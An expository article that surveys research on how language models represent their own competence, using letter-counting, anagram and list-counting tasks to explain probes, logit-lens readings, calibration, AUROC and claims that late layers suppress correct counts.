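# What failures on easily checked tasks reveal about how language models represent their own competence

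## Why easily checked tasks are used to study self-knowledge

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Training on enormous amounts of writing enables it to answer questions, do sums and write code. It can also be wrong with no outward sign, since a false answer usually reads as smoothly as a true one. Researchers therefore want to know whether a model's internal activity differs when it is wrong, and whether the confidence it reports is related to that difference. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied an early version of this question. They asked whether a model can judge if its own answers are valid and predict which questions it will get right.

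Much of this research uses simple tasks, such as counting the letters in a word, adding numbers, sorting a list or unscrambling an anagram. Models that can solve far harder problems still fail on some of them. Researchers use these tasks because a short program can mark every answer beyond reasonable dispute.

### A task that a program can mark

In an anagram task, for example, the model receives the letters *rdnega* and must return an English word that uses all of them. A program checks that the reply's letters, sorted alphabetically, read *adegnr*, and then looks the reply up in a word list. "Ranger" fails the first check because it has a second r and no d. "Garned" passes the first but fails the second. "Garden", "danger", "gander" and "ranged" pass both, so the program can mark answers that its author never thought of. The word list may omit a rare word, but the same list applies to every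 reply.

A *checkable task* is one whose answer a short program can mark right or wrong with certainty. The answer can be long. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) built tasks with long outputs that a program can mark piece by piece. When a model multiplies two matrices, for example, the program compares each entry with the true one and marks −135 wrong if the true entry is 135.

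Most of what people ask of models is harder to check. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) sorts tasks by what the question leaves out. An arithmetic problem contains everything needed to determine its answer. A factual question also has a definite answer, but it depends on information outside the question. For creative writing, no amount of extra information would settle what is correct, because the standard depends partly on the reader's taste. Easily checked tasks come from the first group.

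Trivia questions, from the second group, are often harder to mark reliably than they look. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) cut SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, to 1,000. Most of the cuts removed near-duplicates and other redundant items, but one step removed about a hundred questions whose sources contradicted each other. Another step rewrote numerical answers to accept a sensible range. Before that change, a model could give a defensible figure with high confidence and be counted as overconfident.

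Even test sets of school arithmetic contain errors when people write the questions by hand. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) examined parts of fifteen popular test sets. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every item on which at least one model disagreed with the answer key. One word problem mentions 14 bags of cookies and asks how many bags of cookies there are, but the key gave the answer as 2. On most of the fifteen sets, bad questions and bad keys accounted for more than half of the apparent model failures. The count of faulty items is a lower bound, since the method misses any on which all the models agreed with the key. Even after cleaning, none of the models they tested in January 2025 scored full marks on most of the sets. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026)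 traces errors in older test sets into newer ones that reuse their questions, sometimes across many generated variants.

A researcher comparing two models can tolerate some errors in the correctness labels. These errors are a bigger problem for studying self-knowledge, because nothing outside the model records how sure it really is. *Position* (2026), a paper on measuring uncertainty in language models, points out that researchers judge confidence by comparing it with correctness, so every labeling mistake affects their assessment of confidence. They may then be unable to distinguish a disputed label from a model's misjudgment of its own competence.

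### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Software cuts text into *tokens*, which may be whole words or fragments of words, and the model receives these instead of individual letters. A common word like "garden" may be one token, while the scrambled version *rdnega* is likely to be split into several.

Each token then becomes a long list of numbers, and the lists pass through a stack of processing stages called *layers*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the insides of models, describe the standard design, the transformer. Every layer reads the current list and adds something to it. One part of the layer, attention, brings in information from other tokens. A second part, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms the list at each token separately. If *h* is the list at one stage, the rule is

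*h* (after the layer) = *h* (before the layer) + attention output + MLP output.

The running sum is called the *residual stream*. A *hidden state* is the list of numbers a model holds for one token at one layer.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final hidden state by a table of weights, which gives one score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The model selects a token, appends it to the text and runs again. The *output probability* of an answer is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens. For an answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, it is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Since the product shrinks as answers get longer, researchers often average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead.

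*Stated confidence*, also called verbalized confidence, is the confidence a model reports in words or as a number when a user asks for it. The model produces "90%" the same way it produces any other text, and the arithmetic above doesn't guarantee that this figure matches the output probability of the answer. The gap between the two has to be measured by experiment.

The *logit lens* is one of two common ways to read a hidden state before it reaches the output. It runs a middle layer's hidden state through the model's output layer, as if the computation had stopped there, to see which token ranks highest so far. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a twelve-layer model processes the sequence A B C A B, and the lens may show the correct continuation, C, entering the top twenty candidates at layer 6 and reaching first place only at the end. The method can mislead because a middle layer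 may hold information in a form that the output layer does not decode correctly.

A *probe* is a small classifier or regression, usually linear, that a researcher trains to predict some property from a model's hidden states. A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and turns the total into a prediction. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026), for example, a probe takes the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model has written anything, and predicts whether the model's answer will be right. Its training data were 2,000 arithmetic problems, 1,600 that the model got right and 400 that it got wrong. A program marked the answers, so labelling them took almost no effort.

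Probing requires access to the numbers inside the model. Researchers outside the companies that build the largest systems have that access only when the developer has published the weights, so most probing results come from fairly small open models.

### How to score a confidence signal

Suppose a model solves ten anagrams, gets six right, and states 90% confidence every time. Its confidence is 90% and its accuracy is 60%, so it overstates its chances by 30 percentage points. *Calibration* is the agreement between confidence and the share of answers that are right, and here it is poor. When the stated figures vary, researchers usually group the answers into bins of similar confidence and compute the expected calibration error,

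ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|.

In the example all ten answers fall into a single bin and the sum reduces to |0.6 − 0.9| = 0.3.

Researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure whether a model is more confident when it is right, which calibration does not capture. The AUROC is the chance that a random right answer gets a higher confidence score than a random wrong one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For example, if a model gives 90% confidence to six right answers and four wrong ones, all 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer are tied, so the AUROC is 0.5.

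Suppose a probe of the model's hidden states scores the same ten answers and ranks the four wrong ones fourth, seventh, ninth and tenth. The wrong answer in fourth place is above three right ones, and the wrong answer in seventh place is above one. The probe therefore orders 20 of the 24 pairs of right and wrong answers correctly, for an AUROC of 20/24, or 0.83. The hidden states allow a useful ranking even though the stated confidence doesn't.

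A model can do well on either measure and badly on the other. A model that assigned 60% confidence every time would be perfectly calibrated on these ten answers but have an AUROC of 0.5. Dividing all the probe's scores by a hundred would ruin their calibration but leave the AUROC at 0.83, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Kadavath and colleagues call it "indifferent to calibration" for this reason.

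The effect of bad labels on AUROC can be worked out exactly in a simple case. Take equal numbers of right and wrong answers and flip a random share *p* of the labels. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) derives

measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2*p*) + *p*.

Random labeling errors make a model's self-knowledge look weaker than it is. If one label in ten is flipped, a signal with a true AUROC of 0.9 has a measured AUROC of 0.82, while a signal at 0.5 stays at 0.5. Amit and colleagues reach the same result by a different method.

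Systematic labelling errors are worse than random ones because they can make a probe seem to predict correctness when it doesn't. For example, if a marking rule tends to accept long answers, a probe that detects only answer length will seem to predict correctness. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) found that rule-of-thumb labels produced spurious results of this kind, which persisted when the probe was tested on types of question it had not been trained on. Label errors can also affect comparisons between methods. When *MCQA-Eval* (2025) added artificial noise to correctness labels, the ranking of confidence measures changed.

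### Three things a model might represent

The probe in the anagram example, where the labels are perfect, ranks right answers above wrong ones fairly well. At least three different kinds of information could produce the same score, so the score alone doesn't establish that the model has some internal sense of when it is wrong.

The hidden states might contain the right answer even when the model's output is wrong. For example, the model might write "garned" while the logit lens at layer 20, a middle layer, favours "garden". An *answer signal* is information in the hidden states about what the right answer is. A researcher can compare the two words and see that they differ. The model can register the difference only if something inside it makes that comparison, and the presence of "garden" at layer 20 is no evidence that anything does. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language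 Models* (2026) makes the same point, describing correctness as "a relation between output and world that the model need not represent".

A *correctness signal* is information about whether the model's own answer is or will be right. It could exist without any answer signal. A person guessing at a crossword clue may know they are guessing without knowing the solution, and a model's hidden states might likewise differ between a well-supported answer and a guess.

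Addition lets researchers train separate probes for the true digit of a sum, the digit the model writes, and whether the two match, as in *The Shape of Addition* (2026). When the model gets a sum right, the two digits are identical, so a probe for one also works as a probe for the other. Only errors can show which digit a probe is reading, so a task on which the model almost never fails is of little use for this purpose, even if its labels are certain.

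An experiment by Villuri and colleagues shows how easily the answer and its correctness can be confounded. They gave a small model 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them valid, and asked whether each followed from its premises. The model answered YES every time, but a probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96. Because a model that always answers YES is right exactly when the conclusion is valid, "this conclusion is valid" and "the model's answer is right" are the same label on all 1,200 trials. The simpler reading is that the probe found an answer signal, which represents whether the conclusion is valid. The result does not require the model to also represent whether its own reply is right.

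In the same experiment, the gap between the model's output scores for YES and NO ranked the conclusions at 0.89 without a probe. The scores for YES were consistently too high, and moving the cut-off raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Most of the information missing from the model's answers was available in its output scores, so researchers need to compare a probe with output probabilities before claiming that a model's hidden states contain knowledge its answers don't show.

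The last candidate is the difficulty of the question. A teacher can predict which sums a class will get wrong without knowing anything about the individual pupils, because long sums with many carries are hard for everyone. Similarly, a model's hidden states certainly contain information about the question, and a probe can use it to predict success. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly, and noted that a model might be learning how hard questions are in general instead of anything about itself.

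Because models usually choose tokens with some randomness, a model may solve the anagram *rdnega* on one try and fail on the next. The question is equally difficult both times, so a signal of difficulty gives both attempts the same score, while a signal about the particular output could give them different scores. A probe that reads the hidden state before the first token of the answer cannot distinguish the two attempts, because that state is the same in both. At best, it estimates the model's chance of success on that question.

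Pooling different kinds of questions makes the confusion worse. Amit and colleagues point out that a confidence score can have a high AUROC across a whole test because it ranks answers to easy problems above answers to hard ones, even if it fails to identify the mistakes within any single long answer.

A stricter notion is *privileged self-knowledge*, which is information about a model's own correctness that an outside observer or another model cannot obtain from the same question and answer. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) divides the information in a hidden state into a public part, which any model could extract from the question, and a private part specific to the model, such as whether its attempt to recall a fact succeeded. The test trains one probe to predict the model's errors from its own hidden states and a second probe to predict the same errors from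 another model's hidden states for the same questions. If the second probe does equally well, the test has found no private information in the first model's states, even if both probes are highly accurate.

### What a probe cannot show

A good probe score shows that a property can be predicted from the hidden states, but the probe may be detecting something correlated with that property instead. The arithmetic probe described earlier has an AUROC of 0.93, but that score alone does not rule out that the probe has learned which sums are hard.

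The natural check is an *input-only baseline*, a predictor that sees only the question. If it does as well as the probe, the hidden states have added nothing. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) needed this check in *Character Information in Language Models*, where they probed 16 models for the number of times a letter occurs in a word. They had balanced their examples so that high counts were well represented, and words with three copies of a letter tend to be long. As a result, word length alone predicted the count 44% of the time, compared with 31% for always guessing the most common count. The probes beat the best predictor that saw only the word and the letter in just 2 of the 16 models. After the word list was redesigned to remove the shortcuts, they did so in 14, which showed that the hidden states had held information about the count that the first design could not reveal.

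Probes for correctness often lose much of their advantage when compared with baselines that use features of the question. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, hidden states added at most about 3 percentage points of accuracy to the best predictor built from the prompt, which is within the noise of the experiment. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a gain of about 0.05 in AUROC over a baseline that included features of the question. Gains of that size may be real, but they are much smaller than a probe's raw score suggests.

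Another worry is that the probe learns the task itself instead of detecting what the model represents. A hidden state may contain thousands of numbers, enough for a flexible classifier to memorize its training examples. Belinkov's (2021) review, *Probing Classifiers*, describes a remedy that John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed, the *control task*, in which the researcher assigns random labels to the same inputs and trains the probe again. Success on random labels can only come from memorizing, so the difference between the two accuracies, called selectivity, is a better guide than accuracy on the real labels alone. Linear probes tend to do well on this test and more complex ones badly, which is one reason most studies use linear probes.

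A control task doesn't rule out difficulty as the explanation for a probe's success, though. Its random labels are unrelated to how hard a question is, so a probe that detects only difficulty will fail on them, succeed on the true labels, and pass with high selectivity. Villuri and colleagues argue that claims about correctness should be tested against what someone could predict without access to the model's internals, including from the task's difficulty, the visible text of the answer and the output scores.

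A linear probe's failure also doesn't show that the information is absent. The probe may have been applied to the wrong token or layer, or the information may be present in a form that no weighted sum can extract.

Finally, a probe cannot show that the model uses the information the probe detects, and this limitation matters most for self-knowledge. Researchers train the probe after the model is finished, and the probe's output is never fed back into the model. A hidden state can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. To test whether the model uses it, researchers have to intervene in the computation and observe the result.

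One kind of intervention deletes information. A linear probe defines a direction *w* in the space of hidden states, and the researcher subtracts the part of each hidden state that lies along it:

*h* (edited) = *h* − (*h* · *w* / |*w*|²) *w*.

If a model performs worse on a task after information is deleted from its hidden states, that information probably mattered. Yanai Elazar and colleagues, whose work Belinkov reviews, found that deleting grammatical properties that probes could read very well did not necessarily harm a model's predictions much. In an earlier study by Mario Giulianelli and colleagues, however, using a probe to adjust hidden states improved a model's handling of subject–verb agreement. Models seem to use decodable information in some cases but not others. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a negative case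 in arithmetic. Probes could read the carry at each digit of a sum, but pushing the hidden states along the probes' directions failed to change the carries correctly.

*Activation patching* copies hidden states from one run into another, rather than deleting them, to see which ones change the answer. A researcher might run a model on 27 + 15, where adding the units produces a carry, and save its hidden states. The researcher then runs the model on 21 + 15, which has no carry, and replaces the hidden state at one token and layer with the saved one. If the tens digit of the answer changes from 3 to 4, the copied state contained information about the carry that later layers use. Repeating this over tokens and layers shows where the information takes effect.

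Interventions also have weaknesses. Barez and colleagues note that if deleting information leaves the answer unchanged, the model may still have been using that information, since it may hold a second copy or reach the answer another way. Deletion can also damage neighbouring information, and a patch tests only the location the researcher chose. They recommend using probes to generate hypotheses and interventions to test them. To test a correctness signal, a researcher would alter the signal while keeping the question and answer the same, then check whether the model's stated confidence changes.

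## Counting letters in a word

In August 2024 the magazine *Inc.* printed an exchange in which ChatGPT counted two r's in "strawberry". When the user spelled the word out and counted three, ChatGPT called this a clever way of splitting up the word but said there were "still just two". The linguistics blog Language Log reproduced the exchange in *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"*, and the question became the standard example of a language model failing at something a child can do.

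The usual explanation is that tokens hide spelling. GPT-4o's tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, divides "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry" (Fu, Ferrando and colleagues, 2024, *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*). For each token, the model looks up an *embedding*, a list of numbers learned in training. The embedding for "berry" does not necessarily record that it contains two r's. A model can learn this from text that discusses spelling, but it has to learn the spelling of many different tokens, because the same word can be split in different ways. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) lists variants of "strawberry" with different capitals and punctuation, and GPT-4's tokenizer needs 22 different tokens to cover them.

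Models learn a good deal of spelling this way. Acharya and colleagues placed each word in a sentence that contains no question about it, such as *The word "cat" appears in this sentence*, and probed the hidden states at the word's tokens. In all 16 of their models, a linear probe predicted the word's first, last and most frequent letters more accurately than cues such as word length would allow. About 70% of that advantage was already present in the embeddings, before any layer had processed them.

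Fu and colleagues doubt that tokens are the main obstacle. They asked eight models how many times each letter occurs in each of 10,000 words. GPT-4o, the best of them, made a mistake on 17% of the words, and most of the models failed on more than half. Errors were almost uncorrelated with how common a word was. That fits the objection in Yank-Jacobs's *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count* (2026) that "strawberry" is an ordinary word, so its tokens should be familiar however the software splits it. Errors correlated only weakly with the number of tokens (0.14 to 0.30, depending on the model) and more strongly with the number of repeated letters (0.45 to 0.72). When a letter occurred twice, the models did about equally badly whether both copies were in the same token or in different ones. They usually counted correctly when a letter occurred once, but when it occurred two or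 three times their answers were mostly too low.

Other evidence suggests that tokens matter more. In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) asked open models to count the characters in a word. Without written reasoning, accuracy fell from 97.7% on English words that fill one token to 46.2% on words of six or more tokens. Words with more tokens also tend to be longer, so length may explain part of the fall. But the benchmark also included random strings, which tokenizers cut into smaller pieces than English words. On most tasks, the strings were matched to the words in length. Accuracy on the two differed significantly in 25 comparisons, and the random strings were easier in 23 of them.

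Rabe and colleagues tested the explanation by training small models from scratch, some with ordinary embeddings and some with embeddings that also encode each token's letters. In the largest pair of models, adding the spelling raised accuracy at counting a letter from 12.6% to 27.4%. Access to spelling therefore matters, but a model that has it can still get most counts wrong.

### Current models and small variations

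Until recently, models were weak at character-level tasks. *CharBench* (2025), a test of such tasks, reports an average accuracy of about 50%, with GPT-4o scoring highest at 71%. Counting a letter was the easiest task, and finding a letter's position was harder.

By November 2025 the leading chatbots answered the original "strawberry" question correctly, but Rabe and colleagues needed only a few attempts to find misspelled and invented words whose letters the chatbots miscounted. In April 2026 ChatGPT's official account announced that it could now count the r's in "strawberry". A journalist then asked GPT-5.5 about "cranberry", and it counted two r's instead of three, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass the simple…* (2026). Success on "strawberry" is therefore poor evidence of a general ability to count letters, especially as Rabe and colleagues found signs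 that developers had trained models on that question.

Larger models count a word's characters more accurately. Within one family of open models, Qwen3.5, Larni and colleagues measured accuracy of 70%, 88% and 96% at 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). For the strongest models, the remaining problem on easy tasks is consistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested many simple skills besides counting, using groups of four closely related questions and running each question several times. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but their chance of answering all four questions in a group correctly four times each averaged 86%. If mistakes occurred at random at the single-try rate, that figure would be nearer 60%, so the failures must cluster on particular questions. Most of the failures involved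 images.

Language models sometimes miscount the letters in a word even after spelling it out correctly. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) graded only the final answer in a side experiment on "raspberry" and some invented words, because models often listed the letters correctly in their reasoning and then gave the wrong total. Landymore (2026), in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*, describes a video in which ChatGPT's voice mode spells "seventeen" aloud, with all four e's, and keeps saying it has three. An OpenAI employee explained that voice mode was running an older model, which can pass questions to a stronger one but had not done so.

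### The case for late suppression

In the "seventeen" video, the conversation contained everything needed for the right count. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, argue that something similar happens inside models even when they write nothing out. They studied open models of 2 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They used 10,000 prompts that each stopped just before the count, as in "The number of p's in apple is", and took the most probable next token as the answer. The true counts were divided evenly among 1, 2 and 3.

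Accuracy was close to 33%, the score for guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models answered "1" nearly every time, and always answering "1" would score exactly a third on a balanced set. The 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 spread its answers about evenly over the three counts, whatever the word was. Versions trained to follow instructions mostly answered "1" or "2" and reached about 40%.

The researchers trained a linear probe for each letter and layer to predict how often that letter occurs in a word, then tested it on words not used in training. At the last token of the word, the probes were more than 80% accurate in most layers, whether or not the model went on to answer correctly. In Qwen2.5-3B, probes on single tokens exceeded 90% accuracy in the early layers. Accuracy stayed below 80% at the last token of the prompt, where the model chooses its answer.

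To see where the count gets lost, the researchers needed a finer measure than right or wrong. The first one they used is the *logit difference*, which compares the score of the right count with the average score of the other two:

Δ = logit(right count) − mean logit(other two counts).

If the right count is 2 and the logits for "1", "2" and "3" are 13, 12 and 10, then Δ = 12 − 11.5 = 0.5. Δ is positive even though the model answers "1", because Δ compares the right count's logit with the average of the wrong counts' logits, not with the highest of them. Δ is useful because logits are weighted sums of the final hidden state, so a researcher can calculate how much each part of the model raises or lowers Δ.

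The second measure is the *probability gap*, the probability of the answer the model gives minus the probability of the right one. In the example, if those three tokens share all the probability, "1" has 0.71 and "2" has 0.26, so the gap is 0.45.

Datta and colleagues applied the logit lens to about a hundred prompts that the models got wrong and found that the probability gap widened sharply near the last layer. In Qwen2.5-3B, they attributed about 9% of the probability shifted away from the right count to attention in the final layer, 8% to the final MLP and 4% to the MLP before it. In Llama 3.2, nearly all of the effect, about 7.5%, came from the final MLP. Datta and colleagues call these components a "negative circuit" and conclude that the models often compute the right count and then suppress it. Another study similarly reports that late layers overwrite a count of repeated words.

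Activation patching provided a partial check. The researchers saved hidden states from a prompt about the a's in "apple", copied them into a run about the a's in "ada", and measured how much of the original preference for "1" returned:

share restored = (Δ patched − Δ unpatched) / (Δ original − Δ unpatched).

Attention works through many parallel units called heads, and no single head carried the count to the end of the prompt. One head in Qwen's final layer had a negative share of 10% to 15%, meaning that copying its output from the "apple" run made the right answer for "apple" less likely. This is direct evidence that a component suppresses the right count, though only slightly.

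The logit-lens evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers selected prompts that the model answered wrongly, so at the output the wrong count must be more probable than the right one. The gap between the two probabilities is likely to be near zero in early layers, where the lens may give hardly any probability to any digit. The gap must then widen, and it can do so because the wrong count's probability rises, even if the right count's never falls and was never the higher of the two.

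The drop in probe accuracy at the end of the prompt could also have a simpler explanation. Information about the count may be too weak at that point to determine the answer, so the last layers produce a default "1". Removing the suspected components and checking whether the model then answers correctly would help decide between the two explanations, but the study did not include that experiment.

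### Predicting the count without counting

The argument for suppression also depends on what the probes detected. Datta and colleagues ran no control task. They argued that a probe cannot succeed by memorizing words if no test word appears in its training data. This reasonably addresses memorization, but a shortcut that applies to words in general would also work on new words.

Word length can be a shortcut for counting letters. There is one a in "cat", one u in "sun", two o's in "book", two e's in "tree", three a's in "banana" and three e's in "sentence". A model could get all six counts right without checking any letters, by answering 1 for three-letter words, 2 for four-letter words and 3 for longer words.

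Real word lists are less regular, but the same shortcut spoiled the first counting task of Acharya and colleagues, as described earlier. Their study covers 11 character tasks and 16 open models of up to 14 billion parameters. For each task, they computed a floor, the accuracy of the best baseline that used only the word's length, which letters it contains (ignoring order and repeats), and the letter in question. On the first version of the counting task, length and letter set together predicted the count 68% of the time, which is why so few probes beat the floor.

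In a second version, each count was the answer equally often at every word length, but the floor was still 61%. About half of the questions with an answer of 3 asked about the letter e, so the letter was a clue to the answer. The number of repeated letters was a better clue, since in a word with no repeats, such as "garden", every letter occurs once.

The third version removed these clues too. It used only words with exactly two repeats, meaning two more letters than distinct letters, and chose the letter in question so that it no longer predicted the answer. For example, "eleven", "letter" and "assets" each have six letters, four of them distinct, but e occurs three times in the first, twice in the second and once in the third. Someone who knows only the length, the number of repeats and the letter in question cannot tell which of the three answers is right.

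| Accuracy of each predictor | First version | Length balanced | Length, repeats and letter balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | 44% | 27% | 25% |
| Number of repeated letters | not reported | 59% | 27% |
| Letter in question | not reported | 46% | 22% |
| Best word-only predictor (the floor) | 68% | 61% | 40% |
| Models whose probe beat the floor | 2 of 16 | not reported | 14 of 16 |

These figures come from prompts with three solved examples ("three shots"). With no examples, probes on all 16 models beat the floor in the final version. The floor stays at 40%, well above the 27% for always giving the most common answer, because the set of letters in a word helps predict the answer. For example, a word whose only vowel is e is more likely to repeat it.

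### How much of the claim survives

Most of the 16 models hold a modest amount of information about the count beyond what length, repeats and the choice of letter provide. The best probe at three shots was right about 66% of the time, 26 points above the floor, but two models showed no advantage. The floor is demanding because knowing which letters a word contains already means knowing part of its spelling, so a probe that fails to beat it may still be detecting information about spelling, though not a count.

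Some of this information is present even when the model isn't asked to count. Acharya and colleagues replaced the question with a neutral sentence that mentioned the word and the letter, then probed its final token. About half of the signal above the floor remained, but for the last letter of a word, almost none remained at three shots. They could not trace the count back to the word's own tokens in the same way, because they probed the counting task only at the end of the prompt. It is therefore unclear how much of the readable count comes from counting and how much from general information about the word and letter.

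The accuracy gap between probes and the models' own answers also shrinks under these controls. Datta and colleagues report probe accuracy above 80% and answer accuracy of 33%. On the fully balanced task, the probes of Acharya and colleagues were only about 10 percentage points more accurate than the models' answers, in both the smallest and largest models. Even that gap may overstate how much information the models leave unused, because a probe is trained on hundreds of labelled words to combine faint clues, whereas the model is given three examples.

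The two gaps are not directly comparable. Datta and colleagues gave their models no solved examples, and Acharya and colleagues found that without examples larger models tend to continue the sentence instead of answering, which makes them look worse at counting than they are. The two studies also used different words and different sets of possible counts. Datta and colleagues' probes also covered a count of zero, and for a letter that seldom repeats, such as q, the only possible counts may have been zero and one. Each probe handled a single letter, so the choice of letter could not have helped it, but the word's length and repeated letters could have. Nobody has recomputed the 80% figure against a word-only floor.

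Hidden states often contain more information about the count than the answers show, and small models default to stock answers such as "1". These findings support only a weaker form of the claim that a model has the correct count internally but does not output it. The stronger claim, that a model counts correctly and its last layers then suppress the result, remains a hypothesis.

Even the stronger claim would be only about the answer signal, so it would not show that the model registers its error. For the models that always answer "1", a probe that reads the true count also predicts which answers are wrong. The same problem arose in the earlier logic experiment with the model that always answered YES.

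Llama 3.2 is a better test case because its answers vary. A probe that reads only the true count gives 2 for the p's in "apple" and 2 for the e's in "pepper", so it cannot predict which of the two the model will get wrong. A correctness signal would have to predict this. An experiment to find such a signal would keep the true count fixed, collect right and wrong answers, and check whether the hidden states distinguish them better than the question and the output probabilities do. Arithmetic error detectors that combine a probe for the true answer with one for the model's answer are a step in this direction. Neither Datta and colleagues nor Acharya and colleagues trained a probe on whether the model's count was right or asked any model how confident it was.

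## Counting the items in a short list

Letter counting is complicated by tokens that hide spelling. Counting the words in a list avoids most of that difficulty, because every item appears separately in the text and many common words are exactly one token. Recent models count short lists well. In *The Position Curse*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave models three solved examples and then asked them to count the items in lists of up to twenty. Within the Qwen3.5 family, accuracy rose from 78% at 2 billion parameters to 96% at 4 billion and 100% at 9 billion. Older models, and models given no solved examples, still make many mistakes, which are regular enough to study.

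A model can miscount a short list in two ways. It may never represent the right count, or its hidden states may contain the right count while it outputs a different one. Better training might be the only remedy for the first failure, while a small repair might be enough for the second. In the second case, the model also has at least part of what it would need to recognize its own mistake.

### Ten apples

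Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, gave five small models the word "apple" repeated ten times, separated by spaces, and asked how many times it appears. The 1-billion-parameter version of Llama-3.2 answered 8 and the 3-billion-parameter version answered 14. Qwen2.5-1.5B also answered 8, while two larger Qwen models correctly answered 10.

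The error depends on what is in the list. Llama-3.2-1B correctly counted ten different words and ten repetitions of the digit 1. When the list repeated the word "apple", it answered 8 for both nine and fifteen items. Adding commas between the apples corrected the answers of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B but made no difference to Llama-3.2-1B.

To look for the count inside the models, Venkatesh wrote 13 prompts with 3 to 15 apples and saved the hidden state of the last token at every layer. A linear probe for each layer then predicted the number of apples. The measure of success was

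R² = 1 − Σ(*n* − *n̂*)² ÷ Σ(*n* − *n̄*)²,

where *n* is the true number, *n̂* the prediction and *n̄* the average of the true numbers. Perfect predictions give 1, and always predicting the average gives 0. Each probe trained on twelve prompts and predicted the thirteenth, in turn for all thirteen. In Llama-3.2-1B, R² was −0.17 at the embeddings and above 0.99 from layer 1 onward.

The logit lens shows that the highest-ranked number is 12 going into layer 14 of 16 and is still 12 after that layer's attention part. It becomes 8 after the MLP and stays 8 until the output. The probe's R² at this layer is 0.997. Venkatesh concludes that the model has the right count and that a late MLP overwrites it with a fixed wrong answer.

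The logit lens results fit this account poorly. The MLP at layer 14 changed the leading answer from 12 to 8, both wrong. The leading answer going into that MLP was also 12 for every list of 8 to 15 apples that Venkatesh tested, so whatever the probe detected had not yet made the leading answer vary with the list.

Venkatesh also set the output of this MLP to zero. If the MLP were overwriting a correct count, the model should then have given that count, but it never did. It still answered 8 for 9, 10 or 11 apples, and it answered 16 for 12 or 15. With 8 apples, where its usual answer happens to be right, it answered 7. The MLP clearly affects the answer, but the experiment gives no evidence that it overwrites a correct count.

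Llama-3.2-3B provides better evidence. Its answer for ten apples last changes, from 10 to the incorrect 14, in the MLP at layer 26. Venkatesh replaced that MLP's output with its average over lists of different words. The model then counted 8, 9 and 11 apples correctly, and its answers for 10, 12 and 15 were off by one. Without the replacement, it answered 14 for lists of ten or more. An approximate count, or something close to one, was evidently available to the last layers. Setting the MLP's output to zero worked less well and left the answer for ten apples at 14.

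### When the count is also the length

If every item in the list is "apple", each additional item makes the prompt one token longer. The number of items is then the length of the prompt minus a constant, so a probe that detects only length can score perfectly even if the model has not counted the items.

The R² of −0.17 at the embeddings is no evidence against this. Every prompt ends in the same token, so the last token's embedding is identical in all thirteen. The probe can do no better than predict the average of the other twelve counts, which gives an R² of 1 − (13/12)² ≈ −0.17. The jump at layer 1 shows that attention has brought in information about the rest of the prompt, but that information could be very simple. For example, if attention averages evenly over all the tokens and the prompt contains 30 tokens besides the apples, five apples make up 5/35, or 14%, of the average, and fifteen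 make up 15/45, or 33%. This share rises with each apple, so a probe can learn to convert it into a count.

Thirteen prompts are also few enough for a probe to memorize. To guard against this, Venkatesh tested each probe on counts left out of its training, and Dai and Fan (2026) did the same in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*. But a probe that predicts ten apples after training on nine and eleven only has to interpolate.

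All five of Venkatesh's models failed to count the apples in a list of nine apples and one banana, where the number of apples differs from the length of the list. Qwen2.5-3B, which had counted ten apples correctly, answered 10, the number of words in the list. Its earlier success may therefore have depended on length too, although it could also have overlooked the banana. Venkatesh did not run the probes on these lists, which could have shown whether a probe trained on apples alone follows the count (predicting 9) or the length (predicting 10).

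Statistics can separate length from count when the two don't always rise together. *RepProbe* (2026), which tests whether models can count repeated actions in videos, removed the effect of clip duration because longer clips tend to contain more repetitions. After this correction, one model's probe predictions still correlated at 0.71 with the true count, compared with 0.33 for the model's answers. The same correction is impossible for a list of nothing but apples, since removing the effect of length would also remove the count.

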